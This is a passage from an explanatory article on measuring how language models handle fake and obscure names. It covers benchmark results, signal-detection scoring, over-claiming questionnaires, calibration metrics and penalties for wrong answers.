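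Jung and Gonen tested two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both did fairly well on existence and badly on everything else. Jung and Gonen take this as a sign that reasoning models invent more, in line with earlier studies. Their comparison is weak evidence for that, because the models differ in many other ways, and Gemma 3, which they did not class as a reasoning model, did worse than either on meaning.

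Comparing one model at different levels of effort is fairer. When GPT-OSS moved from low to medium effort, the share of fake terms it explained as real fell from 54.8% to 41.0%. But many of the longer runs hit the length limit before giving an answer, and Jung and Gonen left those out. At medium effort, GPT-OSS finished 80% of its answers about what terms meant, but only 25% of those about where terms came from. Even if every unfinished answer about meaning had accepted the fake, the medium-effort rate would have been about 53%, still slightly below the low-effort rate. No other comparison between the two levels passes that check. At high effort, too few runs finished to compare.

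Specialist training had no consistent effect either. The figures below average the four question types, using fake terms from each specialist's own field:

| Field | General model | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

MedGemma did much better than its base model, though it still treated almost half the fakes as real. Both specialist models built on Mistral did worse than Mistral itself. Training on legal or medical text may have made every term of that style look familiar, or it may have weakened whatever Mistral had learned about declining to answer. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

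### Abstentions that are wrong in other ways

A model can reject a fake name and still mislead the user in the same answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. They checked those claims on the web and found something false or invented in 11 of the 23 answers. Asked about "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be any well-known event by that name, then claimed that a train derailment in Atlanta had grounded a Delta aircraft in 2017. A tester who only wants to know whether the model rejected the name can pass that answer, but one who cares what users will believe afterwards should record the added claim as a separate error.

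Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B accepted the fewest fakes, but they were also cautious about common real names. With common names, models often accepted that the thing was real but replied that it had no particular date or place, which is a fair answer to "Where was X discovered?" if X has no place of discovery. The date and place questions therefore probably make these models look more cautious than they are. Direct questions about real names would measure their caution more accurately.

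### Fake names as stand-ins for rare ones

Rare real names matter more in practice than fakes, but they are harder to collect, and checking a model's answers about them takes an expert. Jung and Gonen therefore tested whether fakes could stand in for rare names. They measured how often eight models abstained on fake, rare and common names, separately for terms and entities and for each of the four question types. Across the 64 resulting combinations, the abstention rate on fakes had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate on rare names, but only 0.322 with the rate on common ones.

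A model that often abstains on fake names for a given type of question will usually abstain often on rare real names too. Someone choosing a model for a specialist field could reasonably use fakes to compare how cautious the candidates are. Most models also abstained in similar ways on both groups, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typo.

The correlation does not show that the two rates are equal. Suppose one model abstains on 90% of fakes and 60% of rare names, and another on 50% and 20%. The correlation is then perfect, although both models abstain much more often on fakes. The correlation also doesn't measure accuracy, since a substantive answer about a rare festival may be correct while any such answer about a fake is wrong. And because the 64 combinations come from only eight models, a few that abstain unusually often or unusually rarely on everything could produce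 much of the correlation. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is calculated as if the 64 observations were independent, so it overstates the certainty.

The more closely a model's reactions to fake names match its reactions to rare real ones, the harder it is to tell real entities from fakes. If the model reacted to both identically, fakes would be perfect stand-ins for rare names, and the model could not tell them apart.

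### Results for models of 2026

All the *PhantomBench* models date from 2025 or earlier, and there are few fake-name results for newer ones. The closest is a test in the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked about made-up concepts, fictional theories and non-existent research, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then with a question that assumed X was real ("How is X typically applied?"). It counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the concept in the first question but answered the second as if the concept were real. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, Mythos Preview was honest in 80.0% of cases and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 76.0%.

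That suggests Mythos Preview was inconsistent about roughly one made-up concept in five. GPT-OSS must have been inconsistent about at least half of the *PhantomBench* terms, because its rates for existence and meaning were about 51 percentage points apart. But Anthropic used different fakes, which may have been easier or harder.

A model that treated a made-up theory as real both times would be consistent, so Anthropic's measure would not count it as dishonest. The measure therefore doesn't show what share of fakes a model accepts. Comparing models on recognition would require the separate results of the direct question.

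Anthropic kept a section on false premises in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. There is no such test in the honesty sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, or its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. Both cards instead report results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer without web search. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstaining earns no points. Opus 5 scored 0.49 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57.

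Those are good scores, but they don't measure how the models handle fakes. Opus 5 gave more right answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones, and Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more of both. A model that has become more likely to answer hard questions about real things may also have become more likely to describe a strike that never happened, or it may have become better at spotting the fake. For a model of late 2026, running the test on that model with new names would give a more reliable figure than borrowing a rate from *PhantomBench*.

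### Getting a confidence as well as an answer

A bare "yes" doesn't show whether a model is nearly certain or close to undecided. There are several ways to get a numerical estimate of its confidence.

For a direct question, the tester can use the probabilities that the model computes for its next token. If the answer has to begin with "Yes" or "No", the confidence that a name is real is

P(real) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

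If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, "Yes" has 0.75 of their combined probability. That figure is badly misleading, because the remaining 0.60 belongs to other openings, perhaps mostly "I'm not aware of". The tester should therefore first check that the two words account for nearly all the probability, adding together variants such as "yes" and "YES". Averaging over several wordings also helps. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. With a reasoning model, the written reasoning has usually determined the answer before the final word, so the number tends to be close to 0 or 1 even if the reasoning was full of doubt.

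You can ask any chat model to give its confidence as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one set, a model had to guess how long a person would live, given their sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was close enough. When that meant within a year, the average stated chance was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. Five of the six models without reasoning gave rounded figures at least 99% of the time. With figures that coarse, a model will often give the same confidence for names it recognises to different degrees.

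Another set from Michael and colleagues is closer to the title game. Each model saw a question with a ready-made answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Slightly more than half the answers were correct, and the rest were invented. The models were again overconfident, which here means they overestimated how likely the supplied answers were to be correct. The same tendency might well lead them to accept a fake name in a question.

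The tester can also ask the same question ten or twenty times, with the model's usual output randomness on, and measure how often the answers agree. For a direct question, the share of "yes" answers is the measure of confidence. For a presupposing question, the tester compares the details. A model that knows a festival should give the same founding year each time, while one that is inventing an answer will often give different years. Researchers use a similar method to check whether references are invented, repeatedly asking the model who wrote them.

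The question has to have an answer that can't be inferred from the name. A model could place the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" in Melbourne twenty times out of twenty without having any information about it. Agreement on the founding year would be better evidence, though a model can also repeat the same wrong year.

Researchers can also ask a model whether its own answer is true. This approach goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether that answer was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. The method worked better when they first showed the model several other answers it had given to the same question, probably because disagreement among them is a sign of guessing.

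For Dock Hill, the tester would ask how the strike ended, then show the model its reply and ask whether that reply is true. This turns a presupposing question into something close to a direct one. A model that has just invented a pay rise might reject it at the second step, but the added detail could also make the fake more believable. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before producing an answer, whether they would know the answer to a question. This avoids showing the model an invented story, but the tester needs access to the model's internals.

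## Scoring the answers

The tester needs both the hit rate (the share of real names that the model calls real) and the false-alarm rate (the share of fake names that it calls real). A low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that the model can tell real names from fakes, because a model could reach 0% by rejecting every name.

### Discrimination and bias

One way to combine the two rates is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments in which people had to decide whether they had perceived a faint signal. In this theory, each name produces some amount of familiarity, and the player says "real" when it exceeds a cutoff. Real names produce more familiarity than fake ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so any cutoff leads to some errors.

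If the amounts in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width, two numbers describe the player:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and is 0 for a player who cannot tell real from fake. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the player leans towards saying "real".

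Suppose model A has 75% hits and 30% false alarms. Since z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 1.20 and c is −0.08. Here is the same calculation for two other imaginary models:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Right in a two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 | 80% |
| B | 95% | 65% | 1.26 | −1.02 | 81% |
| C | 40% | 8% | 1.15 | +0.83 | 79% |

The three models separate real names from fake ones almost equally well and differ mainly in how readily they answer "real". That is the main reason C accepts only an eighth as many fakes as B. In a test with 200 real and 200 fake names, the standard error of d′ would be roughly 0.13 to 0.18 for these models, so the small differences in the table would not be evidence that B is better than C.

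The distinction matters when fixing the model. As *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out, a model may hallucinate because it lacks knowledge or because it asserts things too readily. B's problem is mostly the second. With a cutoff at the midpoint, B would have about 74% hits and 26% false alarms, much like A, without learning any new names.

The last column gives the expected chance that the model picks the real name when it sees one real name and one fake and chooses the more familiar. This chance is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The formula divides by √2 because the model compares two uncertain levels of familiarity, and their difference has √2 times the standard deviation of either level alone. For A, 1.20/√2 is 0.85, and Φ(0.85) is about 80%. A tester can ask both kinds of question and compare the results. If A got only 65% of the pairs right, something other than familiarity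 would be affecting its answers, such as a preference for the first option.

### Where the formulas need care

At a rate of 0% or 100%, z is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of "real" answers and 1 to the number of names before each rate is computed. With 200 real names and 200 fakes, the model that rejects everything then has a rate of 0.5/201 on both sets, which gives it a d′ of 0 (no ability to tell them apart) and a c of +2.81 (a strong bias toward rejecting).

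Easy real names cause a different problem. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs that someone else had supplied. In the first experiment, every model recognised all of its own pairs, so the differences in d′ came entirely from false alarms. If every real name in a test of real and fake names were as famous as Marie Curie, d′ would likewise depend only on the false-alarm rate.

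The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful for names. Real names range from the world-famous to the barely mentioned, so their familiarity probably varies more than that of fakes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that in human recognition memory, the spread for new items is typically about 0.8 times the spread for items seen before. If that ratio held for names, moving a model's cutoff to change its false-alarm rate from B's to C's would by itself raise its d′ by about 0.36. Small differences in d′ between models with very different biases are therefore weak evidence that one model is better at telling real names from fakes. Comparing names of similar familiarity should help, because the real names then vary less.

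The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor score when real and fake names are unequal in number, as *Deceptively simple* explains for experiments on detecting lies. For example, *No evidence that same‐language subtitles improve children's reading fluency* used a title game with 30 real book titles and 15 invented ones, and scored each child by the share of titles classified correctly. A child who ticked every title would get 67%, and one who ticked nothing would get 33%, although neither had shown any knowledge of books.

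The proportion of fakes can even reverse a ranking. On a list with 5% fakes, B would judge about 92% of the names correctly and C about 43%. On a list with 90% fakes, B would judge about 41% correctly and C about 87%.

### The over-claiming technique

Psychologists scored people's knowledge of names this way long before anybody tested chatbots. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) gave students a list of 150 people, events, products and other items to rate for familiarity, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Each of the list's ten categories had 12 real items and three fakes. *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004) reproduces the page on physical sciences, where the fakes "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax" appear among real terms such as "plate tectonics" and "photon".

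In an earlier consumer survey, published in 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked only about nonexistent items and added up the familiarity that people claimed. Paulhus and colleagues objected that this wastes information, because someone who exaggerates should also do so on real items. They also noted that false-alarm rates often rise with hit rates, which mixes up exaggeration with knowledge. They therefore used d′ to measure knowledge and c to measure over-claiming, reversing the sign of c so that a high value meant a readiness to claim familiarity.

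In the first study by Paulhus and colleagues, of 137 students, the hit rate was 44% and the false-alarm rate 25% when any rating above 0 counted as a claim. Those overall rates give a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about +0.41. With the sign used here, the positive c means the students were somewhat reluctant to claim familiarity, even though they claimed to know a quarter of the fakes. The researchers repeated the calculation at the other five cutoffs on the rating scale and averaged the results for each student.

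Discrimination was associated with scores on an IQ test (a standardised coefficient of 0.52) and bias with narcissism (0.35), which is the best argument for separating the two numbers. Bias also changed with the instructions, as students claimed to know fewer items when a note warned them that some did not exist, and more when the researchers asked them to make a good impression. If language models respond similarly, a warning about fakes could change a model's c considerably, so a tester should use the same instructions for every model.

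The meaning of the bias score in people is less clear. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no link with the dark triad, which includes narcissism, but a medium-sized correlation with confidence. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed to know more nonexistent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. For a language model, c is best treated as only a description of its answers.

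Paulhus and Harms also tried a simpler measure of discrimination, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It predicted the students' IQ as well as d′ did (0.52 against 0.51), so the choice of formula hardly mattered in their study. It would matter for the three imaginary models, which score 45, 30 and 32 points on the simpler measure. Model A appears much better than the others only because its cutoff is near the middle.

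Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5 in June 2023, thinking it might reveal a tendency to hallucinate. The model got a perfect score twice, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because it clearly wasn't going to detect hallucinations.

She was right about that questionnaire, but the result is weak evidence about the technique. The questionnaire's real items came mostly from a book listing what an educated American should know, which makes them easy for a model trained on a large part of the web. The fakes may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data. Speed was not very worried about this, partly because many of her tests are hard to find, but Paulhus and Harms had printed one page with asterisks beside the fakes.

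Many models failed later tests that used new and harder fakes. Münch and colleagues asked models to rate their own knowledge of invented bacteria, which is very close to an over-claiming questionnaire. Others have used the yes-or-no format with words. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) recommended this format partly because a program can write and run the tests, and *Around the world in 60 words* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people on the same mixture of real and invented words.

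### How far to trust a "real"

Someone who asks a model about a name wants to know how likely the verdict is to be right. That depends on the model's hit rate, its false-alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the share of names that are fake.

Suppose model A judges 2,000 names, of which 100 are fake. It calls 1,425 of the 1,900 real names real, and 30 of the fakes. Of its 1,455 "real" verdicts, 97.9% are therefore right. The same model does much worse on other mixtures:

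| Share of fakes | "Real" verdicts that are right | "Fake" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.9% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
| 90% | 21.7% | 96.2% |

Most of the names that A rejects are real when fakes are rare, and most of the names it accepts are fake when fakes are common. Even C, a stricter model, has this second problem. It accepts only 8% of fakes, but on a list with 90% fakes, only 36% of the names it accepts would be real.

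A user can't work out which row applies from a balanced test, which has equal numbers of real and fake names. Names that a user copies from a museum guide probably belong near the top of the table. The newspaper summer reading list had ten invented books among 15. On a list like that, A's "real" answers would be right about 56% of the time if the titles were as hard to judge as those in its test.

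### Scoring confidence

A confidence lets the tester do more than count verdicts, but there are several ways to score it and they can disagree. Here is a made-up model that judged 200 names, half of them famous and half obscure, and stated how confident it was in each verdict:

| Names | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90% | 80 | 76 |
| Famous | 60% | 20 | 16 |
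| Obscure | 90% | 20 | 14 |
| Obscure | 60% | 80 | 44 |

To compute the expected calibration error, the tester groups the verdicts by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The error across all 200 names is zero because the model was right on 90 of the 100 verdicts it gave with 90% confidence and on 60 of the 100 it gave with 60% confidence.

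The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to whether the verdict is right, and 1 if every right verdict has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

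| Measure | All names | Famous | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 75% | 84% | 66% |
| Share right | 75% | 92% | 58% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The pooled calibration is perfect because underconfidence on famous names cancels overconfidence on obscure ones. On the obscure names, the model's Brier score is no better than if it had given 50% every time, and its 90% verdicts are right only 70% of the time. The pooled AUROC is misleadingly high, above that of either group, because the model is both more confident and more often right about famous names. Within the obscure names, where a user most needs the model's confidence, it barely separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

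Real models show a similar pattern. When Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4o on guessing how long a person will live, its average confidence was 59.8% and its average chance of being right was 54.5%, a fairly small gap. But its overconfidence grew by about six percentage points for every ten-point rise in the difficulty of the question. A tester should therefore calculate these figures separately for each band of familiarity, especially since overconfidence on obscure names has already been measured.

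Even within one band, a well-calibrated confidence can be useless for telling which answers are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two imaginary models. The first always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5. The second is right 80% of the time, and states 95% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.16, but its AUROC is 1, and a user who accepted only the answers given at 95% would never accept a wrong one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones and confidence that matches the share of answers that are right.

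Cacioli also measured AUROC for four small models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the confidence. Gemma 2 9B answered the most questions correctly (62.7%) but had the lowest AUROC (0.76), while the base version of Llama 3 8B answered the fewest correctly (47.8%) and had the highest AUROC (0.85). The most accurate model therefore does not always have the most informative confidence, but four models are too few to establish a general trade-off, and the pattern did not hold on a second set of questions.

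These figures also depend on marking the answers correctly. In Cacioli's earlier paper, Mistral 7B appeared better than the chat version of Llama 3 8B at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But the marking program had missed many right answers that came inside a longer sentence, 53% of them for one model and 26% for another. After the correction, Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, below Llama's 0.83. Asking for a plain "yes" or "no" about a name, rather than making an open request for facts about it, avoids most of this trouble.

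### What a wrong answer should cost

Many models will also answer "I don't know", and the tester has to decide how to score that. In a human version of the game, used in *Language Experience Predicts Eye Movements During Online Auditory Comprehension*, players saw 65 authors' names and 65 fakes, with buttons for "Author" and "Don't know", so a player who was sure a name was fake had to press the same button as one who had no idea.

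For language models, it is better to count abstentions separately from errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, because an expression of uncertainty warns the user. Only 35% of the papers they audited defined hallucination that way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that confident errors should be distinguished from expressions of uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

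Kim and colleagues further divide confident errors by whether any rewording of the question produces the right answer, and they recommend trying about ten rewordings. This test is sensible for open questions but not for the title game. A model that answered "real" or "fake" at random would have a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it knew the answer. For yes-or-no questions, the share of wordings that get the right answer is more informative.

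To combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in one score, OpenAI proposes choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So a model that wants the highest score should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

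Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini but far more wrong ones, so it ranks higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

The title game needs a larger penalty than open questions. One of the two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a penalty of 1 point, abstaining is never better than picking the likelier verdict. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should say "real" if it gives the name more than a 75% chance of being real, "fake" if it gives less than 25%, and "I don't know" in between.

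How well this works depends on how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On the obscure names, the made-up model stated 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, it would answer them all. Its stated confidence implies a gain of 0.6 points per name, but it would lose an average of 0.2 points per name.

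## Famous and obscure names: what confidence follows

If a model is 90% confident about a famous name and 60% confident about an obscure one, its confidence may reflect what it has learned about each, or only how familiar each name is. These explanations are hard to tell apart because models learn more about famous things. They can be distinguished only in less common cases, such as an obscure fact about a famous composer, or a forgotten poet whose birthplace the model happens to have stored.

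Researchers had established by 2023 that accuracy falls as names get rarer. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in a quiz set and found that models were right more often when there were more such documents. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar relation with Wikipedia page views, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they built from Wikidata. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that models lacking knowledge of something rare often give a fluent wrong answer instead of expressing uncertainty. These findings leave open what the models' stated confidence varies with.

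### Confidence against a false document

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) took 200 questions from PopQA, half about the entities with the most page views and half about those with the fewest. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. For example, the document about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965, called him a politician.

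Six models from 2024 to 2026 answered three versions of each question. Two of the models answered both with and without extended reasoning. In the first version, the model saw its own earlier answer and then a message with the false claim. In the second, it had to answer from the document alone. In the third, it had to rely on its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. Each time, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave its final answer.

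Across all questions, confidence rose with page views (rank correlation 0.305). Nearly all of that correlation came from the difference between the two groups, since models tended to give famous entities a 5 and obscure ones a 3. Among obscure entities alone, the correlation was essentially zero (−0.005). A model that gave every famous name a 5 and every obscure name a 3 would also show a correlation overall and none within either group.

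This result does not establish that fame stops mattering for obscure names. The 100 least-viewed entities out of some 14,000 all have very few views, so their fame hardly varies, and confidence could follow fame quite closely across the whole range without showing it here. Testing entities of middling fame would settle the question, but the experiment included none. The figure also seems to include the document-only answers, where the rating meant confidence in the document. Its p-value of 0.81 implies roughly 2,300 responses, nearly all of the 2,400 about obscure entities.

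For most of the models, Jeripity Venkata also recorded whether the model answered the question correctly before it saw any false document. Among the obscure entities, models were slightly more confident when they had answered correctly (r = 0.134). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Suppose a model answered half of the questions correctly and was confident on half of them. With a correlation of 0.134, it would have answered correctly on about 57% of the questions where it was confident and 43% of the others, so a user would learn very little from its confidence.

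Confidence also predicted whether the model followed the false document. For obscure entities, each extra point on the confidence scale went with roughly 38% lower odds of following it, while page views did not predict this. However, the model gave its rating after writing out its reasoning, so the rating may partly describe a decision it had already made, which makes this weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

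The models differed in what their confidence followed. These are the correlations over both groups, for models without extended reasoning:

| Model | With page views | With having known the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's confidence follows knowledge as much as fame, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama respond more to fame. The table supports this only weakly. Models know more facts about famous entities, so the difference between the famous and obscure groups would create a correlation in both columns even if confidence were unrelated to the particular fact. Gemini's scores also leave little room for any correlation, because 91% of them were 5s, compared with just over half of Claude's.

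Claude was also the only model whose confidence, over all the versions, had no relation to whether it followed the false document (r = −0.022). For every other model, lower confidence went with following it (−0.156 to −0.230). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude often following the document with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge, which cancelled out the normal relation in the first version. But in those two versions combined, Claude's confidence about obscure entities strongly predicted its choice (r = −0.587), so this explanation can't be complete. The safest reading is that a rating of 4 from Claude can mean different things under different instructions.

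### When the famous answer is wrong

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and grouped the answers by how famous the chosen option was. The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 across the groups, but their accuracy fell from 45% when they chose a little-known option to 3% when they chose a very famous one.

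This pattern comes mostly from the way Abdallah and colleagues built the questions, so it does not mean that models know famous things less well. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question, and a program picked three of them by page views. In the Popular Trap version, which produced these figures, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one. The program then scaled fame within each question so that the most famous option scored 1, and counted any score above 0.7 as high.

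One of their questions shows the effect of scaling. The right answer, Marie de' Medici, scores 0.356, and a wrong option, Marguerite of Valois, scores 1, so a model that chooses Marguerite has made a "high" choice and is wrong. In the Popular Trap, the option that scores 1 is always wrong, and the right answer can count as high only if it is nearly as famous as that option. Almost every high choice is therefore a mistake by design. Abdallah and colleagues also report that when models got a question wrong that they could answer without options, they chose a more famous option 99.8% of the time, but this version allows no other kind of error.

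A fairer test is whether the same questions get harder when the wrong options are more famous. They did not for the 22 open models, whose average accuracy was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% in the Popular Trap and 43.3% in a reverse version meant to make the right answer the most famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous wrong answer is sometimes easy to rule out, which would partly hide any tendency to pick famous names. The reverse version also differed less from the random one than intended, because the program used random wrong options whenever it couldn't find three less famous than the right answer. That must have happened often, since most of the right answers were obscure.

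Larger commercial models did show an effect on a set of 874 questions:

| Model | Random wrong options | More famous | Less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong answers lowered these two models' scores by six or seven points. The models do favour familiar names, but the effect is much smaller than a fall from 45% to 3%.

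In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one very famous name and two obscure ones. The models picked the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer only 11%. The two obscure names took the remaining 55%, or about 27% each, so fame made a name slightly more likely to be picked. The models' failure to reject all the names was a much bigger problem. It resembles the problem in the title game, where a model has to say that a name belongs to nothing.

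The flat average for confidence hides differences between models. On one set of questions in the Popular Trap, Gemma 2 9B gave its chosen answers an average probability of 83% and was right 38% of the time. A model like that adds many confident wrong answers, which raises the average for famous choices. Within most models, confidence fell somewhat as the chosen option became more famous, with a rank correlation of −0.38 for Phi-4 and −0.39 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Since the famous options were the wrong ones, these models were less confident when they were wrong, though still too confident.

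### Uncertainty that the model does not state

A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to what it has available. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to read uncertainty from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. To make the training labels, they had the model answer each request once and then 20 more times with random variation. For each claim in the first answer, they looked at the other answers that took a position on it and recorded the share that contradicted it.

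They then tested the detector on biographies written by Qwen3-14B. AUROC here is the chance that the detector rates a claim the model mostly contradicts as more uncertain than one it mostly repeats:

| Monthly page views of the person | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.951 |
| Under 10,000 | 0.937 |

The detector worked almost as well for the least-read people as for the most famous. If hidden states encoded only how familiar a person is in general, the detector could not have sorted the claims within each group this well. But somebody with 9,000 readers a month is hardly obscure, and the results may be worse for people with only ten.

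The model was unsure less often about famous people. On average, the other answers in the training data contradicted 48% of what the model wrote about the least-read people and 16% of what it wrote about the most-read. Zhang and colleagues sensibly balanced their test set to remove most of that difference. Otherwise, the detector could have done fairly well just by recognising famous people.

Asking the same model for its confidence gave an AUROC of only 0.593 across all the kinds of text in the test. This comparison favors the detector, because the model gave a single confidence number for all the claims in an answer, typically about 15. When the researchers asked the model whether its answers were true, it replied "True" for 93.8% of the claims, and the AUROC was close to chance (0.526).

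The labels measure agreement between answers, not truth. If a model gives the same wrong birthplace 20 times, the claim is labelled certain, and the detector is trained to rate it that way. To check how much this matters, five people judged 2,000 of the claims and found 18.6% false. Among the claims left after removing the fifth that the detector rated most uncertain, 10.5% were false. The detector therefore helps to find false claims but still misses many. That check mixed all kinds of text, while the figures by fame rely on the agreement labels, so it is less certain that the detector finds errors about obscure people equally well.

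### Famous somewhere else

A name can be obscure in English and known to everyone in Thailand. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, had native speakers write 1,064 questions about local history, customs, beliefs and expressions in 11 languages, using local sources. Here are four of the 21 models that they tested:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
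| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Among the models Chen and colleagues single out, GPT-5.2 had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 34 percentage points, while Qwen3-Next had a gap of 68 points.

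The gaps are so large partly because of how Chen and colleagues chose the questions. Question writers could try their questions on commercial models first. If GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or Doubao then answered a question correctly in more than three of five runs, reviewers looked at it again and could revise or replace it. Selecting questions that models get wrong will make the models look overconfident, even if they are well calibrated on everything a Thai or Korean user might ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 39 points is also inconsistent with its accuracy of 67.9%, because a model that accurate would be overconfident by only about 32 points even if it always stated 100% confidence. The calibration test may have used a harder subset of the questions.

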